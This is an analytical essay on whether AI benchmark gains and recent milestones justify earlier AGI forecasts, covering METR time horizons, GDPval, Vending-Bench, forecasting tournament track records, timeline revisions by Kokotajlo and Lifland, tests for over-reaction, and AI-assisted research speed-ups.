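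METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

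### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate is useful to a programmer who checks each result and discards the bad ones, but it would be much too low for a system that sends its work straight to customers. This contrast came up in the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. METR also publishes time horizons at an 80% success rate, and they are far shorter.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
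|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Between the last two models in the table, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only four minutes. Opus 4.6 could apparently do some very long tasks that the previous model could not, but it was not much more reliable on short ones. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this could be chance, and METR says the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years.

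Most jobs need more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result. If we extend Opus 4.5's curve that far, it reaches 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute. This is only a guess, but it shows that a five-hour horizon is little evidence that a model can do work that has to be right every time.

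### What happens on messy tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. *Messy tasks* have unclear goals and slow or ambiguous feedback, and often involve other people. Bloom and colleagues rated their tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people use the results, stresses that no model in the original paper scored above 30% on the messiest half. But Bloom and colleagues found that models were improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR has since found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when it is scored automatically.

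OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests professional work more directly, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first round, they judged the best model's work as good as the professional's or better in just under half of the cases. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. But each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets one attempt, with no client to question or satisfy. GDPval is therefore a better test of whether a model can produce individual pieces of office work than of whether it can do a full week of the job.

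Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI systems run businesses, tests longer stretches of work. In its simulation Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year, dealing with suppliers who may overcharge it. Gemini 3 Pro led when the test appeared in November 2025, finishing the simulated year with about $5,500. Andon Labs thought a good strategy would earn around $63,000. However, real customers are less predictable than a simulation.

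Our forecaster's shop also has a real counterpart. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, while people did the physical work. The model found unusual products on request, but it sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. A second phase with newer models and better tools went considerably better. This was a single shop whose customers enjoyed trying to fool the AI, so neither phase is much evidence of how often an AI shopkeeper would succeed elsewhere.

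METR's November update included work that requires judgment. The models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Expert opinion is probably the best measure available for such work, but it is slow and expensive, and the judges may raise their expectations as models improve.

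The largest body of evidence on real work comes from inside OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company measured its own product and had to estimate how long people would have taken. Its researchers may also give the agents harder tasks as they improve, in which case the table understates the progress.

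### Is the gap closing?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that results like these discredit the famous charts. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons that people extrapolate from test scores are 33 and 41 times as long, and he argues that the gap is growing.

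Part of this gap comes from the human times. METR's professionals had never seen the projects, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours could then take an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes. Naam acknowledges this and notes that his gap is much larger than tenfold, but the correction could still reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. His longer horizons come from a rule of thumb that converts a general index of AI ability into hours, not from METR measurements.

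Naam's claim about growth depends on which success rate we use. If we fit a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two figures for March, and another to its two for October, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes. It doubles every five months, which is close to the four months that people quote for METR's tasks. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. The exact numbers are unreliable, because each curve is based on only two points and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. But they suggest that Naam could be right about work that agents do dependably, even if agents are improving at almost the usual pace on work that they complete half the time.

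A similar comparison isn't possible for the other messy tasks because their results aren't on the same scale as METR's time horizons. GDPval measures how often experts prefer a model's work, Vending-Bench 2 is scored in dollars, and METR's judges rate whether a design is above the bar. It is therefore unclear whether going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is faster or slower than three doublings of a time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

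Researchers could test directly whether models' disadvantage on messy work is shrinking by setting the same tasks in a tidy version and a messy one. One group of models would get a full specification and an automatic marker, while another would get a vague request from a client who changes her mind. Researchers would also have to time people on both versions and repeat the test with each new generation of models, which would be expensive.

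### Scores that rise together

Models seldom improve on one test alone. A model that sets a record in programming usually also does better in mathematics, science questions and computer use. Researchers can therefore combine dozens of tests into one index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that the peculiarities of any one test have little effect. Naam reports that among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five points on that index went with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. Since the index can predict a different kind of measurement, it reflects more than skill at particular tests.

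Averaging helps most when the errors are independent. If 20 tests each measure a model's ability with an error of about 10 points, some too high and some too low, their average will typically be off by only about 2 points. A leaked question in one test or an unsuitable harness in another then hardly matters. But if all 20 tests also overstate ability by 10 points because every question has a short answer that a program can mark, the average will overstate it by 10 points too, however many such tests researchers add.

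The second kind of error matters most for AGI because most tests contain the sort of task on which companies can train models automatically. Scores that rise together across such tests show that the ability isn't confined to one of them, but not that it extends to running a shop. Children's scores in spelling, arithmetic and shoe-tying also rise together with age, but we can't tell from those scores which children will be able to run a business.

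A broad index is still better evidence than a record on a single test. If a new model gains ten points on one programming test, the gain might come from leaked questions, targeted training or a better harness. If the model improves on 20 different tests, with the same harness as its predecessor and unpublished questions, those explanations become much less likely. But our forecaster should count the 20 gains as one piece of evidence. If she thinks that messy work is the main obstacle to AGI, she should give more weight to a modest improvement in designing useful experiments, judged by people who didn't build the model, than to another record on the index.

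## Have forecasters reacted too slowly or too quickly?

Forecasters who have learned to discount record scores may worry that they now discount them too much. They can check by comparing earlier predictions with the actual scores. Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI yet, but the deadlines of many narrower forecasts have passed.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, offered prize money for predicting the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The entrants came from Hypermind, which pays people for accurate probabilities. Steinhardt graded the first round in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

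| Test | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exams from school to professional level) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Progress was slower than forecast only on the altered images.

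Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had not tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 per question. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by then.

The MATH record appeared on the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. The forecasters' clearest mistake was being too confident in a narrow range. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had tried few methods on MATH, and that scores on an earlier language test had risen from 7% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

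For the second round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. By June 2023, the MATH record had reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU record was moderately above his median for that benchmark. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than him, while Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Two results are a small sample, but they show that people can correct for an earlier surprise without overshooting.

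### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, which included questions about AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

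| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we read the first three rows as the chance of a score at least that high, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The superforecasters' highest figure was 20.1%, and the chance that three independent figures would all be that low or lower is under 1%. For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the chance is about 8%. But the scores weren't independent, because better language models raised all of them, so the superforecasters' record is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it would be if they were.

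The participants were too optimistic about some technologies, so they weren't too pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

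### The forecasts for 2025

A later survey had 421 respondents, who came mostly through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. They already expected rapid progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

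| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is expert level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
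| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exactly right, two were too low, and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained why models scored below that forecast, but OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about a sixth of the test. The forecasters may therefore have overestimated the test's quality more than the models' ability.

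The revenue error is more interesting because revenue comes from customers paying for something they find useful. The survey gave respondents a slightly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But the threefold growth that some respondents assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion.

Forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated AI systems' test scores. But they overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI publications, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no bias across all the questions combined. Whether forecasters seem to react too slowly therefore depends partly on how many questions are about tests.

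Todd (2026) reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when these leaders said something would happen in six months, listeners should have expected it in six to 18 months.

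### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming and then research at a leading AI company, and become far more capable than any human by the end of 2027. The group chose to write a detailed story partly so that it could later compare the scenario's pace with actual progress.

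AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the actual record was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached by October. Actual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The scenario has AI begin to take over research 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would take about 32 months and happen in late 2027.

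The 65% depends on how the authors combined the measures. They averaged within categories first because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Progress on time horizons was at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, but they had made a mistake in that graph. Progress was at 104% of the pace their model implied once they had corrected it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the grade to 70–90%. It had also dropped some of the older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, which may explain part of the rise. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that these estimates put AI's contribution to research speed five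 months *ahead* of the scenario.

That is one measure at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Naam reads OpenAI's internal data the other way, because the length of tasks its agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. Both readings could be right if AI speeds up research mainly through work that people check.

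*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving earlier than its authors' median forecasts. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but when the scenario was published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By early 2026, when progress was supposedly lagging behind the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, later than even the slowed-down scenario implied. Kokotajlo had also underestimated the pace of progress before. In a 2021 forecast that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as remarkably accurate, he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

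Other forecasts were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists four prominent ones as missed: Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site selects high-profile predictions, so its low success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Grading by deadline also counts a miss of a few months the same as a miss of decades. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of its code, so Amodei's forecast had become roughly true of his own company, while Hinton's remains wrong because hospitals still need radiologists.

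Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave it about a 6% chance.

### How AGI dates have moved

Forecasts of AGI itself have moved earlier over the past few years, though not steadily. In 2022, Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers gave median dates of 2060 for machines that can do every task and 2164 for the automation of every occupation. By December 2024, these had moved to 2042 and 2098. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have shortened from about 50 years to about five.

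Kokotajlo and Lifland have the best-documented individual forecasting records. They define AGI as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than matching people in general. The last row of the table comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the other rows come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

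| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all said in a new update that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

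Other recent forecasts are far apart. Lee (2026) compares several in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027". A panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel defined AGI as beating the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. Benaich's report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade its prediction. The *State of AI Report* does grade its own predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten.

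### Movement without new evidence

Some of these dates moved for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2026, for example, The Guardian and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Several mistakenly compared the most likely year from the 2025 scenario, 2027, with the median from his new forecast. His median had moved later, but from 2028, not 2027.

Forecasters can also change the level of capability they think a system needs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change. He lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had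 impressed him. That model's measured time horizon was already in his calculation, so he had to be careful not to count the same evidence twice.

Forecasts also depend on what they assume. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by some year on that assumption, but also sees a one-in-five chance that governments or companies will delay it past that year, should put the actual chance at 40%.

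Another problem with surveys is that different people answer each time. If researchers with long timelines stop replying, the median forecast moves earlier even if nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, the organisers would need to ask the same people again.

Forecasts also shift as time passes without AGI. At the end of 2026, a forecaster who gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year should put the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 at 40%. If 2027 passes without AGI, that chance falls to 37% and her median date moves a year later, even though she has seen little that surprised her. Someone whose median date stays the same as the years pass is therefore becoming more optimistic about progress.

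This makes it harder to interpret Metaculus forecasts for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone than AGI. The median forecast moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while test scores kept rising. Forecasters may have been disappointed, but the date can also slip because the question has fixed criteria and no one has yet shown that a single system meets them all.

Changes of mood are harder to distinguish from responses to evidence. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, then two months later described them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. Wiblin's video about why experts' timelines had lengthened came out just as opinion reversed. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the faster rate it had shown since September 2024. Some reaction made sense because the new agents were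 much more useful, but anyone who had followed the index should have been less pessimistic in October and less surprised by the agents in December.

### How to test for over-reaction

Conservation of expected evidence implies that nobody should be able to predict whether a rational forecast will rise or fall on average. Forecasters who react too slowly tend to keep revising in the same direction as they come to understand the evidence fully, while those who react too strongly tend to reverse their revisions.

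Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. Anyone who had noticed the pattern in 2023 could have guessed that his median would keep moving earlier. Lifland says that in 2021 he generally assumed people working on AI were biased towards short timelines, which may have made him slow to respond to the evidence. His later moves, to 2035 and then back to 2033, look more like over-reaction.

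The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a more general test in 2021. It compares two quantities:

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. A change from 20% to 30% contributes 0.1², or 0.01.
- *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability. It is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20%, and zero for someone who is certain.

Their result is that, for a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes only a few lines. For any change in *p*,

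(new *p*)² − (old *p*)² = (change)² + 2 × (old *p*) × (change)

The change averages zero, so the last term averages zero too. The average of *p*² therefore rises by the average squared change. The average of *p* stays the same, so the average uncertainty, *p* − *p*², falls by that amount.

For the shop milestone, our forecaster starts at 20% and has a 36% chance of moving to 33.3% and a 64% chance of moving to 12.5%. Her expected movement is 0.36 × 0.133² + 0.64 × 0.075² = 0.01. Her uncertainty starts at 0.16 and afterwards averages 0.36 × 0.222 + 0.64 × 0.109 = 0.15, so it also falls by 0.01 on average.

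Now suppose that over three years her forecast of near-term AGI goes from 20% to 40%, then to 25%, then to 35%. The movement is 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.1² = 0.0725, but her uncertainty has risen by 0.0675, from 0.16 to 0.2275. Changing her mind this much while becoming less sure is a sign of over-reaction.

The comparison still proves very little, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average, even for a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule exactly, as ours does. If the shop milestone happens, her movement is 0.018 and her uncertainty rises by 0.062, so she seems to over-react by 0.08. If it doesn't happen, her uncertainty falls by 0.045 more than her movement, so she seems to under-react. The three changes in the longer path correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.7, 0.5 and 1.6, which ordinary evidence could easily produce.

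Greenblatt's forecasts of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 follow the same pattern. They fell from 25% to 15%, then rose to about 26%, a movement of 0.022, while his uncertainty rose by 0.005. In the discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster who had just corrected his own comparison with Kokotajlo and Lifland said his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Some of the movement in such forecasts may therefore come from reconsidering old evidence.

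Someone asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make it more certain about when AI will automate coding. It replied that uncertainty should fall on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily rise. A rise would be most likely if progress was slower than expected, since the remaining probability would then be spread over more years.

A fair test needs many separate questions. Hundreds of people forecasting AGI do not provide hundreds of tests, because they all react to the same model releases and the question is still open. Researchers could instead track how the same people revise their forecasts on dozens of questions that are settled within a year or two, about test scores, revenue and products. If movement greatly exceeded the fall in uncertainty across all of those questions, that would be good evidence that the forecasters over-react to news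 about AI.

The November updates can't be judged this way yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Quickly, There's No Time* surveys them, thinks they go in the right direction but that many people should have made them months ago. He also worries that some are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at a little under 50%. A forecaster who moved from 25% to 60% because of METR's findings treated those findings as 4.5 times as likely in a world where such a researcher arrives in 2027 as in one where it doesn't. That is a large ratio for one rough estimate from one company, unless the forecaster had been ignoring other evidence.

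### Does underestimating tests mean underestimating AGI?

Forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress should arguably shorten their AGI timelines too, because the same beliefs produce both forecasts. Someone who expected language models to find competition mathematics very hard probably expected them to find many other things hard. Lifland reasoned this way in July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores. He moved his median from 2060 to about 2050 and raised his chance of AGI by 2036 from a little over 10% to about 20%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2. By early 2024 his median was 2038, so in hindsight even this correction seems to have been too small.

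The tournament's results on climate technology support him. Forecasters overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so their underestimates of AI seem to come from how they thought about AI rather than from general caution about technology.

The argument against either answer is that a forecaster can predict every test score perfectly and still be wrong about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil and Lifland disagree more about what a high score means than about how fast scores will rise. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and views about long-term risks. If long-timeline forecasters had been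 wrong about AI in general, we would expect them to have done worse.

Test scores also tend to rise faster than people expect, because tests consist of tasks that models currently fail and companies then work on those tasks. Nobody has a comparable method for training a model to run a business well, so forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH may be roughly right about messy work, or may even overestimate progress there. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are the best evidence against his claim about usefulness.

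On balance, the record justifies a modest shift towards earlier dates for someone who shared the superforecasters' expectations in 2022 and hasn't changed her view of AI since. It doesn't justify one for someone who expected the test scores and doubts their relevance. A forecaster who has already moved her dates earlier because an AI won a gold medal shouldn't move them again because others failed to predict it, since that would count the same event twice.

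The next questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

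## Does the recent run of milestones justify expecting AGI soon?

Several prominent researchers brought their forecasts forward in November 2026. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Inc. Russia reports that he raised this to 65% during a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, by no means all of which had been independently checked. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026). By superintelligence he meant AI far beyond human ability and powerful enough to overthrow governments.

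Press coverage made such forecasts harder to interpret. In the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026), experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance. Christiano's own figure for the chance that it arrives by then is one in three.

Legg's move from 50% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. If our forecaster starts at 20% and finds the same evidence equally strong, she should move to 32%. Most of the difference between their estimates comes from what they believed before November, so she has to look at the reasons instead of adopting his number. Most of the debate is about six arguments, three for inferring from recent milestones that AGI is close and three against.

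### Measured progress has sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores are calculated by assuming that a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty, so researchers can compare models that took partly different tests.

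The record on this index used to rise by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and put the pace at about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The current pace is similar in both analyses, but the size of the increase differs.

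Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the speed-up more formally. It fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and measured how well each predicted the following six months. It did this for the index, METR's time horizons, a collection of mathematics tests and a coding test called WeirdML. On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models.

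Several curves that keep getting steeper fit almost as well, so the data don't yet show whether the pace increased once or will keep increasing. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions companies have been training for. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could easily have gone undetected.

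The index's growth rate is useful for predicting when AGI will arrive only if we know what score would correspond to AGI, and nobody has identified that score. Suppose a forecaster believed that AGI needed 100 more points. It would be 17 years away at the old pace and 7 years away at the new pace of 14 points a year. That is a large change for someone who still assumed the old pace, but the pace changed two years ago. A forecaster who already uses the new pace has accounted for the speed-up, so another record that falls on the trend line gives her almost no reason to change her estimate.

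The jump with Claude Mythos Preview would have been a reason to move if it had lasted. Even its size is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on its own version of the index, which relies mostly on internal tests, and hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, explains that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. On the public index, Claude Fable 5, the successor that Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 when the trend predicted 162.0. Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out 12 days earlier, scored 157.7, and OpenAI held the record at 161.7. Anthropic had gained almost 5 points, but about 4 of them only brought it level with a competitor. (Epoch AI's data don't include Mythos Preview itself, which may have been ahead of the trend when it appeared.)

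Wiblin adds that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos heavily in their own research during the two months after the jump, when progress fell back to its usual rate. If AI-assisted research were already accelerating itself, progress should have stayed fast in those months. He stresses that two data points so close together aren't enough to be sure. He also repeats a rumour that Mythos is about five times as large as earlier Claude models, and expects a similar jump every year or two, whenever a company trains a new largest model from scratch. A forecaster who agrees should expect the next jump whether or not AGI is near, and change their forecast only if progress stays fast afterwards.

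Wiblin also shows how badly a short trend can mislead. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing as fast as it did in the first half of 2026, it would equal the current output of the world economy by early 2028.

### AI is doing some of the research

AGI could arrive earlier than any past trend implies if AI speeds up its own development, a process known as *recursive self-improvement* (RSI). Company leaders now describe this as already under way. In the personal blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. In November, OpenAI rated the self-improvement capabilities of a new model, Astra 6.2, as "High".

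These remarks come from people with a product to sell, but Anthropic has published figures. Besides the 80% of merged code that Claude writes, the company reported that each employee now ships eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. It is tempting to read this as research going eight times as fast. The correct calculation is *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change,

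overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times as fast, her research goes 1.8 times as fast. If it used to take a fifth of her time, her research goes only 1.2 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time at all, these speedups would rise only to 2 and 1.25 times. Eight times as much code is also probably less than eight times as useful, since people tend to write the most valuable programs first.

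The rest of the work raises the question of whether Claude can choose what to study. When Anthropic looked at cases where its researchers believed they had gone in the wrong direction, it found that Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. Wiblin points out that people are easier to beat when one looks only at their admitted mistakes. Where researchers thought they had chosen well, the model had a better idea 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in one decision out of ten, Mythos would improve on about 24% of their decisions overall. That would still be very valuable, provided they could tell which ones. Anthropic also had AI systems judge which direction was better, although these systems could see how each had turned out.

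METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is better evidence, because it concerns progress itself and comes from outside the company. But HeadTopics notes that the estimate covers only tasks with clear scores and that METR couldn't publish some of the data behind it. Ramez Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal figures suggests a much weaker effect.

The METR figure is compatible with both a constant twofold speed-up in research and a runaway loop in which the speed-up itself keeps growing. Over three years, the constant speed-up would produce six years' worth of progress. If the speed-up instead doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8, the same three years would produce 14 years' worth.

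Sceptics think the loop will soon run short of computing power. AI researchers need chips to try out their ideas, and a company that replaces its staff with millions of AI workers will have no more chips than before. As a rough model, suppose the speed of research is proportional to

(number of researchers)^*a* × (computing power)^(1 − *a*)

where *a* measures how much researchers matter compared with chips. A hundredfold increase in researchers, with the same chips, then makes research 10 times as fast if *a* is 0.5, 4 times as fast if it is 0.3, and only 1.6 times as fast if it is 0.1. Wiblin reads the documentation that Anthropic published with Mythos as implying that the company considers chips much the more important of the two. The model leaves out the possibility that very good AI researchers would find ways to get more from each chip.

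History offers some support for the sceptics. An AI researcher told Wiblin that parts of his doctoral work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks largely to shared software. That is loosely a 365-fold productivity gain, but the field progressed no faster than before, presumably because the remaining problems were harder. Anthropic has likewise grown from tens of employees to thousands without a comparable acceleration in progress.

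Large gains in researchers' productivity have happened before when AGI was far off, so a twofold speed-up is weaker evidence for near-term AGI than it first appears. It is still more probable if AGI is near, especially for someone who expects AGI to come from automated research. METR's estimate probably deserves the most weight of the evidence for a near date, and it would deserve much more if someone repeated it at another company with public data.

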